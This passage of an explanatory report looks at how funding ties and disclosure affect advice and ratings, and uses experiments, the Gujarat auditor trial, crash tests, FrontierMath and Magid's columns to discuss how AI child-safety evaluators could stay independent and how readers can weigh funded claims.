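
One proposed reason advisers exaggerate more after disclosure is moral licensing, meaning that they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. They may also exaggerate to offset how much they expect the other person to discount their advice. The coin-jar results can't separate the two motives, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and concluded that either can make advice more biased. If the same happens at nonprofits, a director who has written "OpenAI is one of our funders" at the top of a guide might feel freer to be generous about ChatGPT further down.

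Estimators discount too little partly because of anchoring. A number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even if they know the number is worthless. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting answers that were 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, or an artificially low one. Others got a vague warning that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. None of the warnings had a detectable effect on the answers. Risk ratings may anchor readers in a similar way. A parent who reads that a chatbot is a "moderate" risk, and then learns that the chatbot's maker funds the rater, may still start from "moderate" when judging the risk.

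### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they trust less. For the first of six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people on the street in Pittsburgh. Half of them chose between two dice with different prizes, and the other half advised them. Nearly everyone in an earlier test had preferred die A. Some advisers, however, would get a roll themselves only if the chooser picked die B. In the disclosure group, these advisers wrote, "it is in my interest that you choose die B", handed over the note and watched the chooser decide.

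The share of choosers who picked the worse die was 42 percent without disclosure and 76 percent with it. With disclosure, choosers whose advisers had recommended the worse die trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable about refusing it. Sah and colleagues compare following the advice to giving money to a beggar, because the disclosure feels like a request once both people know what the adviser wants. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) later found that people also worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation.

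The first dice experiment offers some evidence of moral licensing too. When choosers picked die B, advisers could privately choose either die for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62 percent took the better die, compared with 33 percent of those who hadn't. Advisers who hadn't disclosed seem to have been more reluctant to take the die they had steered the chooser away from. A second experiment with larger prizes found a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

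The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In the fourth experiment, 77 percent of choosers picked the worse die after the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. The share fell to 60 percent when the experimenters disclosed it and the adviser knew, and to 43 percent when the adviser didn't know. In the first experiment, 42 percent picked the worse die with no disclosure, so this last kind of disclosure seems to have avoided the pressure without making people more careful. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and slightly different prizes.

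Privacy also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When choosers decided after the adviser had left, knowing the adviser would later learn the result, 42 percent picked the worse die with disclosure and 12 percent without it. A parent who reads Larry Magid's column at home is under much less pressure, because Magid will never know whether they took the advice. The problem is more likely at a school meeting where a speaker from a funded group discloses the tie and then asks parents to try an app.

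### Physicians and industry-funded trials

Readers can also react too strongly to a disclosure. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying each trial's rigour and outside funder (industry, the National Institutes of Health or none). The physicians recognised good methods, but they rated industry-funded trials as less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. This was true even of large, well-designed trials, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). Kesselheim and colleagues thought that credibility should depend mainly on a trial's methods.

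NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the doctors. A company can leave out harmful side effects, compare its drug with a weak rival or never publish a disappointing trial, and readers can't see any of this in a summary of a rigorous-looking study. The Cochrane review's findings support this argument, so some discount was reasonable. Nobody can measure whether the physicians discounted too much, because an invented drug has no true effect. Cain and colleagues could measure their estimators' mistakes because the coin jars had true values. A doctor who ignored every industry-funded trial would certainly miss some useful drugs.

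Other doctors have reacted less to disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such statements greatly affected their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic to be about as credible whether or not they read that industry had funded it, though they were critical of drug companies. Since trained readers differ this much in how they respond to disclosure, parents probably do too.

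### When advisers can refuse the money

In the coin-jar and dice experiments, advisers couldn't avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can avoid it. Advisers knew how many dots in a 900-dot grid were filled in, but advisees saw only nine of the dots. Advisees earned $5 for a guess within ten dots of the right number. In the first experiment, advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse, increasing the average overestimate from 29 dots to 92.

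Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers choose how to earn their money. They could keep the $10 reward for getting an advisee to guess at least 100 dots too high, or take $5 for an accurate guess. The conflicted payment was chosen by 63 percent of advisers who didn't have to disclose their choice, but only 33 percent of those who did. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the proportion of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most of the advisers who refused the conflicted payment gave ethical reasons.

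In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, mandatory disclosure similarly reduced the share who accepted a conflict of interest, from 39 to 16 percent. Advisers who accepted one gave advice that was about 145 dots too high, whether or not disclosure was mandatory.

Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, with 24 percent of advisers accepting the conflict of interest. All those who refused it disclosed their choice to their advisees, as did just over half of those who accepted it. But the experimenters told advisees whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Parents get no such notice when a guide omits its funders, and they may not draw the right conclusion from the omission. Sah and Loewenstein note that films released without screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't suspect that the studio had something to hide.

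This is the most encouraging evidence for disclosure rules, and the National PTA's decision to stop seeking Meta's money under public scrutiny is consistent with it. But an adviser in the experiment gave up only a few dollars, whereas a small charity might have to lay off an employee. Cain also warns that advisers may change their arrangements to avoid a disclosure rule. If a rule covered grants but not early access to products, a company and a nonprofit might choose early access instead.

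### From coin jars to parents' guides

Researchers disagree about how far the laboratory results apply elsewhere. Sah and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers faced sanctions or dealt with the same person repeatedly and had a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also gave advisers reputations to protect in a coin-jar experiment, but concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the positive results come from experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious.

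Staff at internet-safety nonprofits mostly seem to believe what they write. A parent who looks for signs of dishonesty in Magid's columns will probably find none, but will learn little from that about whether ConnectSafely's guide to Meta AI leaves something out.

Real disclosures are also less clear than the laboratory ones, which stated exactly what the adviser would gain and from which choice. "Supported by Meta" doesn't explain how praise for a chatbot might help the group that gives it. In *A very first clue on the subject*, a 2026 study of German readers' views on research summaries, many participants welcomed statements about funding and conflicts of interest. But one participant, discussing a summary about video games, couldn't see why a researcher's seat on a biotechnology company's advisory board was a conflict.

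Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosing a conflict can make readers trust a blogger's expertise more, and so find the post more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. This is probably the closest experiment to a parent reading an online column. A parent could easily take "ConnectSafely advises Meta on safety" as a credential, but "Meta pays ConnectSafely" is harder to read that way.

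The experiments are least informative about omissions. Estimators knew that the advice was too high and could correct it by guessing lower, but a parent can't correct for a missing warning in the same way. A disclosure on ConnectSafely's guide to Meta AI might have made parents wary, but they would have needed another source to learn about sexual role play. According to Sah and colleagues, people are more likely to follow advice from someone without a conflict when they can easily see several opinions with disclosures side by side. A school website could give parents the same benefit by putting a funded guide next to an independent review and naming the funders of both.

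Parents could also be too skeptical of industry-funded groups. A parent who distrusts everything these groups publish would ignore the Youth AI Safety Institute's warning about ChatGPT for Teens, even though that warning goes against a funder's interest.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of research on disclosure, shifts the emphasis from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. Similarly, most of the writers covered by *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (2025) considered disclosure necessary but not sufficient, though the review collected their arguments and did not test them. A nonprofit that names its funders still has to decide who chooses its tests, who sees a draft and what happens to a grant after it gives a funder's product a bad review.

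## Which arrangements protect an evaluator's independence?

An evaluator's independence depends largely on who picks it, who pays it and whether anyone checks its work. In a field experiment with pollution auditors in India, changing all three cut false reports by about 80 percent. Most safeguards for AI evaluators make smaller changes than the experiment did, and each leaves some way to influence the evaluator.

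| Arrangement | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing company money | Fear of losing a company's grant | Reliance on companies for access, or on one foundation | Lost income |
| Capping any one funder's share | Fear of losing that funder | Interests that several funders share | Turning down large gifts |
| Pooling funds under a separate body | Each company's choice of whom to fund | Interests that all the donors share | Another organisation to run and trust |
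| Multi-year gifts | Self-censorship before yearly renewals | Gratitude, and the final renewal | Funders are stuck with a poor evaluator for longer |
| Written publication rights | A funder burying a result | An evaluator softening it unprompted | Companies may share less confidential data |
| Fixing methods in advance | Changing the pass mark to suit the results | A test plan that was lenient from the start | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
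| Releasing test data | Lenient scoring that nobody notices | Tests that nobody ran | Companies can train their models on the prompts |
| Separating ratings from fundraising and lobbying | Testers worrying about donors or allies | Leaders who oversee both sides | Extra staff and less shared expertise |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the state regulator. The regulator could take away a dishonest auditor's licence, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about $480 on average for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

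Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot. A factory couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
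2. **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900, whatever they reported. It covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the back-checks but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

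Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the two systems.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

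Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59 percent did. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

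The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water rather than air. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from honest reports.

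Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But pay for accuracy began a year later, and reported pollution jumped at that point, which suggests that it helped. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer. The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether a permanent fund paid for by the factories would work as well.

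### What chatbot testing could copy

Random assignment would be fairly easy to copy for tests that need only an ordinary account, because evaluators can run them without the company's permission. A public agency could keep a list of qualified evaluators and randomly draw one for each chatbot. But Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms to draw from, and far fewer child-safety groups can test a chatbot thoroughly. If only four groups were on the list, a company could build friendly relations with all of them. Adding university laboratories to the list would make that harder.

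AI companies could pay into a central pool in proportion to their number of teenage users, with no say over who received the money. The payments would probably have to be compulsory, because a company that disliked its results could otherwise stop paying, and evaluators would again have a reason to keep it happy.

Back-checks probably transfer best. A second team could rescore a random fifth of the saved conversations, which would reveal lenient marking, and rerun a fifth of the prompts, which would reveal whether the first team had kept only the flattering replies. For the test of ChatGPT for Teens, that would mean about 800 prompts. Suppose a tester marks ten failed replies as passes. The chance that the random fifth includes at least one of them is:

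1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 percent

A single disagreement between an evaluator and a back-checker could be an honest mistake, so back-checks are better at catching an evaluator who is consistently lenient than one who does a single favour. Chatbots' answers also vary from day to day, as pollution does, and the back-checkers in Gujarat dealt with that variation by comparing many readings.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to copy. A second team can check whether a reply contains a hotline number, but nobody can measure whether a product's risk is "moderate" or "high". A bonus for matching the second team's overall grade would reward evaluators for guessing what others will think. Paying bonuses only for facts the second team can check would be safer.

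None of these changes would reveal that an evaluator had failed to test a subject, such as the sexual role play missing from ConnectSafely's guide to Meta AI, so the agency running the pool would also have to list the harms that every evaluator must cover. As in Gujarat, honest reports would improve products most if an unfavorable one led to a penalty or a loss of customers.

### Crash tests and credit ratings

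Common Sense Media compared its Youth AI Safety Institute to independent crash-testing. The best-known American crash-tester is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). More than 100 car insurers and two of their trade associations provide all of its funding, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. Insurers pay out less when their customers have fewer and milder crashes, so they gain from tests that expose dangerous cars. Their interests differ somewhat from drivers', since insurers also want cheap repairs, but they have little reason to want a dangerous car to get a good grade.

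IIHS buys most of its test cars from dealers, so carmakers can't supply specially prepared ones. If a carmaker requests a test outside the regular schedule, it reimburses the institute for the vehicle. The separation isn't complete, because IIHS lets carmakers run some tests themselves and submit the results for verification.

The ratings seem to have made cars safer. When IIHS began publishing them in 1995, about half of the vehicles it tested rated "marginal" or "poor", according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Virtually all have earned "good" on the original test since the 2013 model year, and the institute has introduced harder tests.

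Credit-rating agencies have the opposite arrangement, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront. That makes it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee over a disappointing rating, but the issuer can still choose another agency next time.

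The Youth AI Safety Institute falls between these two models. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund it, which is more like carmakers paying for crash tests than insurers doing so. But an AI company can't avoid a grade by going to another evaluator, as a bond issuer could, because the Institute also tests products from companies that don't fund it.

A tester would resemble IIHS more closely if its funders lost money when a chatbot harmed a child. Health insurers might qualify, since they pay for psychiatric treatment. An insurer that covers AI companies against lawsuits is a less clear fit, because AI companies would be its customers and it would gain from fewer successful claims whether chatbots became safer or legal defences improved.

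Chatbot testers would still lack data like the insurers'. IIHS's sister organisation collects claims from companies with more than 85 percent of the US private car insurance market, and can see which car models lead to more injuries. Without a similar record for chatbots, a tester can't easily find out whether products it rates "high risk" harm more teenagers than those it rates "moderate".

### Refusing or limiting company money

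METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies, so those companies can't fund it through their staff. It accepts access to models and a significant amount of free use, and discloses both. The free use is still a financial tie, because METR would otherwise have to pay for it or do less testing. A company could also withdraw it after a bad report.

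Refusing company money is expensive for METR. It hires people who might otherwise work at the AI companies, so it has to compete with those companies for staff, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained. Refusing the money could be less expensive in some respects for a child-safety group, which can test what teenagers see with ordinary accounts and needs psychiatrists and patient testers more than engineers whom OpenAI also wants to hire.

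Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, charges the companies market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on its evaluation. These sensible rules keep the payment easy to understand, but the customer still picks the evaluator and decides whether to hire it again, a control that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat.

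An evaluator that takes little money from companies may rely on one philanthropic donor instead. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI and tests models, lists its donations of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. Since 2022, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million, and the other donors with published amounts have given about $2.2 million combined. Coefficient Giving therefore supplied about 96 percent of the donations with published amounts. Its share of Epoch's total income is lower, because Epoch also earns money from contracts and receives smaller gifts.

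A cap would prevent this, but at a high price. If no funder may supply more than a share *c* of total income, the largest gift a group can accept is:

largest gift = income from everyone else × c ÷ (1 − c)

A cap of 25 percent limits a donor to a third of the income from all other sources. Going by the listed donations alone, Epoch could have taken only about $740,000 from Coefficient Giving instead of $47.8 million. A strict cap suits an established group with many donors, while a new one might have to start with a high cap and lower it over several years. There should also be a cap on the industry's combined share. FOSI gets more than half of its revenue from technology companies, and could continue to do so under a 10 percent cap on each company.

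Multi-year gifts make renewal decisions less frequent. Under a one-year grant, every critical review comes out within a year of a renewal decision. If a company pays for five years at the start, the evaluator can criticise it for most of that period without putting the next payroll at risk. Savings as large as ConnectSafely's have a similar effect. Neither prevents a company from choosing a friendly group in the first place, and the group may well still feel grateful after the grant ends.

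### FrontierMath and the right to name a funder

Groups often answer questions about funding by citing their editorial independence. PROJECT ROCKIT, for example, has a clause protecting its freedom to criticise platforms. Epoch AI had a similar freedom when it built FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI models, but had agreed not to name its funder without permission.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, when earlier models had managed less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). The problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have seen them in training. But OpenAI had paid for the test, and Epoch disclosed this only around the time of the announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Many didn't know about OpenAI's role, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post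 on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder reported that Epoch admitted making mistakes.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and most of the solutions, but Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly, asked for it before launching the benchmark in November 2024, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract never prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was responsible for not telling them.

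These terms don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but readers who didn't know about the arrangement had no reason to ask whether it had. OpenAI, which held the record score, had also seen more of the test than its rivals. A contract that protects an evaluator's findings should therefore also let the evaluator name its funder from the start and describe what data the funder can see. Epoch has promised to disclose both. It now lists its contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others by year, but not the amounts.

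### OpenAI's research grants

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) called for proposals on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, offering up to $1 million per project and $5 million in total. One of the ten criteria is whether people could trust a project's findings, including any that reflect badly on AI companies. Applicants also have to disclose their industry funding. These terms are an improvement on those of the $2 million programme for research on AI and mental health that OpenAI (2025) announced in December 2025, whose call for proposals did not mention trust in the findings as a criterion.

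OpenAI does the scoring, which is a weakness. A panel of its experts and advisers picks the winners, may prefer research on ChatGPT, and considers how well a project complements the company's internal research. Holman and Bruner's model of drug research showed how a company can skew a field by choosing among honest researchers. A criterion for independence should keep out researchers who would distort their results, but it can't prevent OpenAI from choosing independent researchers whose questions suit the company.

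Grantees must send OpenAI a progress update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report later. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it. SmarterArticles (2026) points out in a critical blog post, *The Experiment Already Running*, that encouragement doesn't guarantee a right to publish. The call gives OpenAI no power to block publication, but it leaves further terms to the grant agreements. If grantees found that ChatGPT harmed lonely teenagers and never published the study, OpenAI would know the result from their reports, but parents wouldn't.

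OpenAI's $2 million pledge from November has stronger terms, which protect researchers' control of their conclusions and the publication of negative results. The money goes to a research network under an international coalition on children's rights and AI, which 18 states and several UN agencies launched in July, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). This puts a separate body between the company and the researchers. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who will choose the teams, which matters as much as who controls the conclusions.

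The pledge supports tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits to children. These tools could influence many later studies, including ones that OpenAI doesn't fund, so outsiders should check what the tools leave out. For instance, a questionnaire about time spent with a chatbot might miss emotional dependence.

### Methods, test data and lobbying

Evaluators can fix their methods in advance with little effort. In the test of ChatGPT for Teens, for example, the score depended heavily on whether advice to tell a trusted adult counted as a referral. An evaluator who chose the definition after seeing the replies could make the same product look poor or nearly adequate. Publishing the definition and the pass mark beforehand removes that choice. Evaluators can still report unexpected problems, as long as they label them as later additions.

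Releasing the test data lets outsiders rescore the replies, but it also gives companies the questions. This matters less for crash tests, because a carmaker that strengthens its doors to pass a side-impact test has usually made the car safer. An AI company could train its chatbot to answer 200 published prompts well and leave it just as likely to fail a teenager who words the problem differently. Epoch addressed this problem in FrontierMath by holding some answers back. A chatbot evaluator could publish half of its prompts after each round and keep the other half secret for the next. If a product then improved much more on the published half than on the secret half, its maker had probably trained it to answer the published prompts.

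Some evidence supports keeping raters away from the business side. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one credit-rating agency, where an internal team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The monitoring team may have had other advantages, but the result fits the idea that people judge better when they don't have to win the next contract.

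The effect of lobbying on independence is less clear. IIHS campaigned for decades for compulsory airbags while also running crash tests, and its ratings don't seem to have suffered. Its funders wanted safer cars, and its tests and campaign both promoted them. Common Sense Media is in a harder position, because it negotiated a ballot measure with OpenAI and also grades OpenAI's products. It has set up a separate institute for the ratings, but the institute's announced conflict rules cover its advisers and not its testers. The separation would be stronger if the head of testing had a fixed budget and the final decision on grades, and took no part in fundraising or talks about legislation.

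## How should a reader weigh a funded commentator's claims about AI?

Readers can weigh a funded commentator's claim by working out how much of it depends on trusting the speaker and discounting only that part. It is a mistake to reject a claim because a company pays the person making it, or to ignore the payment because the person disclosed it. Praise for a funder usually deserves a bigger discount than criticism of one. The same approach works for the industry's critics, who have funders and interests of their own.

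### When it is fair to ask who paid

In October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The reporter was paid through a fellowship run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. One of Tarbell's funders is the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and that appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure.

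The disclosure was a good idea, but the tie gave nobody a reason to doubt that the subpoenas existed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted the text of some of the demands himself. Rejecting an argument because of its author's circumstances, such as income, is a circumstantial ad hominem, which is a fallacy when the audience can examine the argument or evidence directly.

If a rater calls a chatbot safe without publishing test results, readers have only the rater's word, and any interest the rater has in the outcome is fair evidence of how far to trust it. Courts similarly distinguish testimony from argument. A lawyer may ask an expert witness who is paying them, because the jury has to rely on the witness's judgement. But pointing out that a client pays the lawyer doesn't refute the lawyer's argument.

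A reader still has reason to discount a funded commentator's claims after the funding is disclosed. A rater who favours OpenAI will still favour it after telling readers about the money, and in some experiments advisers gave worse advice once they had disclosed a conflict of interest.

### Putting numbers on the discount

A likelihood ratio measures how far a statement should move a reader. It is the probability that someone would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. The reader multiplies it by the odds they started with:

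odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The following numbers are invented. An independent rater calls safe products safe 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones safe 20 percent of the time. A rater that favors its funder calls the funder's safe products safe 95 percent of the time and its unsafe ones safe 50 percent of the time. The reader initially assumes a 50 percent chance that the product is safe.

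| | Independent rater | Rater who leans towards the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of "safe" | 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 | 95 ÷ 50 = 1.9 |
| Chance that the product is safe after "safe" | 82% | 66% |
| Likelihood ratio of "unsafe" | 80 ÷ 10 = 8 | 50 ÷ 5 = 10 |
| Chance that the product is unsafe after "unsafe" | 89% | 91% |

The leaning rater's praise is much weaker evidence than the independent rater's, because the leaning rater praises half of the unsafe products and the independent rater praises a fifth. The leaning rater's criticism is slightly stronger evidence, because it condemns only 5 percent of the funder's safe products, but it also gives fewer warnings.

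Even the leaning rater's praise raises the chance that the product is safe, from 50 to 66 percent. A reader who treats funded praise as a sign of danger overcorrects, because it would be one only if the rater praised unsafe products more often than safe ones.

Readers seldom know whether a funded rater leans. If they think there is an even chance that it does, they can average the underlying percentages in the two columns. The rater would then call 92.5 percent of safe products and 35 percent of unsafe ones safe. That gives a "safe" rating a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, so the reader would put the chance that the product is safe at 73 percent.

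The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial belief. A parent who gives a chatbot a 20 percent chance of being safe would raise that to 53 percent after the independent rater's praise, but only to 32 percent after the leaning rater's.

Endorsements from several funded groups add less evidence than they seem to. Two "safe" verdicts from leaning raters have a combined ratio of 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6, which is still below the ratio for one such verdict from the independent rater. Even that figure assumes the two raters make mistakes separately. If both rely on the company's description of its product, as groups quoted on launch day may have to, the second verdict adds almost nothing.

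Criticism of a funder would deserve less extra weight if some of it were staged. If the leaning rater also condemned a random fifth of its funder's products for show, it would call 60 percent of unsafe products and 24 percent of safe ones unsafe. The ratio of those two rates would fall from 10 to 2.5. A group could produce much the same effect without a secret arrangement by being hard on funders to prove its independence.

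One way to judge whether criticism is staged is to ask how much it could hurt the company's business. A complaint about a confusing settings page would do almost no harm. OpenAI could lose customers over the Youth AI Safety Institute's advice to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, so that advice is probably not staged.

Nobody has measured these error rates for any internet-safety nonprofit, so a reader can't calculate the true ratio for an organization like Common Sense Media. But trying a few plausible values shows which assumptions matter. In this example, nearly all the damage comes from how often the rater excuses an unsafe product.

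### How much a claim depends on trust

Funding matters more for some claims than for others, even within one article.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a reader can check | How much funding matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Parents can set Study Hours in ChatGPT | The settings | Hardly at all |
| Reported test | ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 23 percent of replies | The prompts, replies and scoring rules, if the tester publishes them | Somewhat, because the tester chose all three |
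| Forecast | AI will help platforms remove more abuse images | The reasoning now and the outcome later | A good deal until the outcome is known |
| Value judgement | The benefits to teenagers outweigh the risks | The facts behind it | A good deal, though readers can apply their own priorities |
| Omission | A chatbot guide that leaves out sexual role play | Other people's accounts of the product | Most of all |

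A single sentence can combine factual claims with opinion. If a funded commentator writes that OpenAI "has taken sensible steps to protect teenagers", readers can check whether it took the steps. Testing is needed to show whether they work, and "sensible" is the commentator's opinion. The commentator may also have left out a step that OpenAI considered and rejected.

To catch omissions, reading a second source with different funders will usually help more than rereading the first one suspiciously.

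### Larry Magid's column on AI and safety

The May 2023 column *AI Has Risks But Can Also Make Us Safer* is a good exercise because it contains nearly all of these kinds of claim. Magid, the chief executive of ConnectSafely, argued in it that people were hearing a lot about the dangers of generative AI and should also know about its benefits for safety. The column listed uses in computer security, fraud detection, medicine and content moderation. It also covered many risks, including scams, disinformation, job losses, virtual child abuse images and AI that evolves in ways that harm people.

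Readers can easily check some of Magid's claims, such as his reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks and that Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in development. Technology companies' funding of ConnectSafely does not make either report less reliable.

The claim that AI was already making vehicles safer needs more support. Magid gave Tesla's "Full Self Driving" as an example, while calling the name misleading. Crash records could show whether cars using it have fewer accidents than comparable cars, but Magid cited none.

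Readers also had to trust unnamed sources, whose employers and past predictions they couldn't look up. Magid wrote that "industry insiders" were optimistic about using AI to police social media, and quoted an unnamed security expert who thought AI would help defenders at least as much as attackers. The phrase "industry insiders" at least hints that some of these sources had a stake in the answer.

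Another source was ChatGPT, which Magid had asked how generative AI can make people safer. ChatGPT would probably have answered that question with a list of benefits whether they were large or small. The list is therefore weak evidence of their size, and each item needs separate evidence. Magid told readers exactly what the question was, so they could spot the problem themselves.

Magid concluded in the column that AI is a "double-edged sword", like fire and kitchen knives, and that he was, on balance, excited about it. This is a value judgement that a cautious optimist might well have made whether AI later turned out to be fairly good or fairly bad for children. It would be weak evidence even from a writer with no financial ties, so Magid's funding gives readers little reason to discount it further.

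Magid's 2023 column didn't mention teenagers becoming attached to chatbots or getting advice from them about suicide. Those omissions stand out now, but ChatGPT was less than six months old then, and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths came later. Magid has since written about both the attachments and the lawsuits. The omissions give readers a reason to look for newer advice but little reason to suspect bias.

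The disclosure at the end of the column said that ConnectSafely gets financial support from technology companies that use generative AI. It was in the right place and made clear that the money came from the industry under discussion, but it didn't name the companies or give amounts. The column discussed products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Tesla, and readers couldn't tell which of them, if any, were paying ConnectSafely. The disclosure in Magid's October 2025 article on Meta's AI characters did name the companies.

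A list of funders still wouldn't cover working relationships. In *At Safer Internet Day, teens seek safer, smarter tech design*, Magid described hosting about 100 students, lawmakers, educators, police and executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, TikTok and other technology companies in Sacramento. These contacts help Magid learn what the companies are planning, and they are also a reason to stay on good terms with them.

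None of this shows that money changed Magid's opinion of AI. Columns from before ConnectSafely's first company payment would be better evidence.

### Who funds the critics

Critics of AI companies also have funders, some of whom hold strong views on AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began as the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It helps fund Tarbell, whose fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and other news organisations. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the foundation has ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and that Tarbell has pledged $10 million for AI journalism by the end of 2027.

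Tarbell says it never directs its fellows' coverage, and Coefficient Giving says it has no part in coverage decisions. As with the company-funded groups, these assurances don't rule out a selection effect. Tani found that Tarbell fellows had produced real scoops, some of them positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which counts against a simple bias towards one company. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

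Political opponents use funding ties to attack critics. In *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) accused TIME of hiding funding ties behind an alarmist cover story on AI. If the ties were relevant, TIME should have disclosed them, but failing to do so wouldn't by itself show that anything in the story was false.

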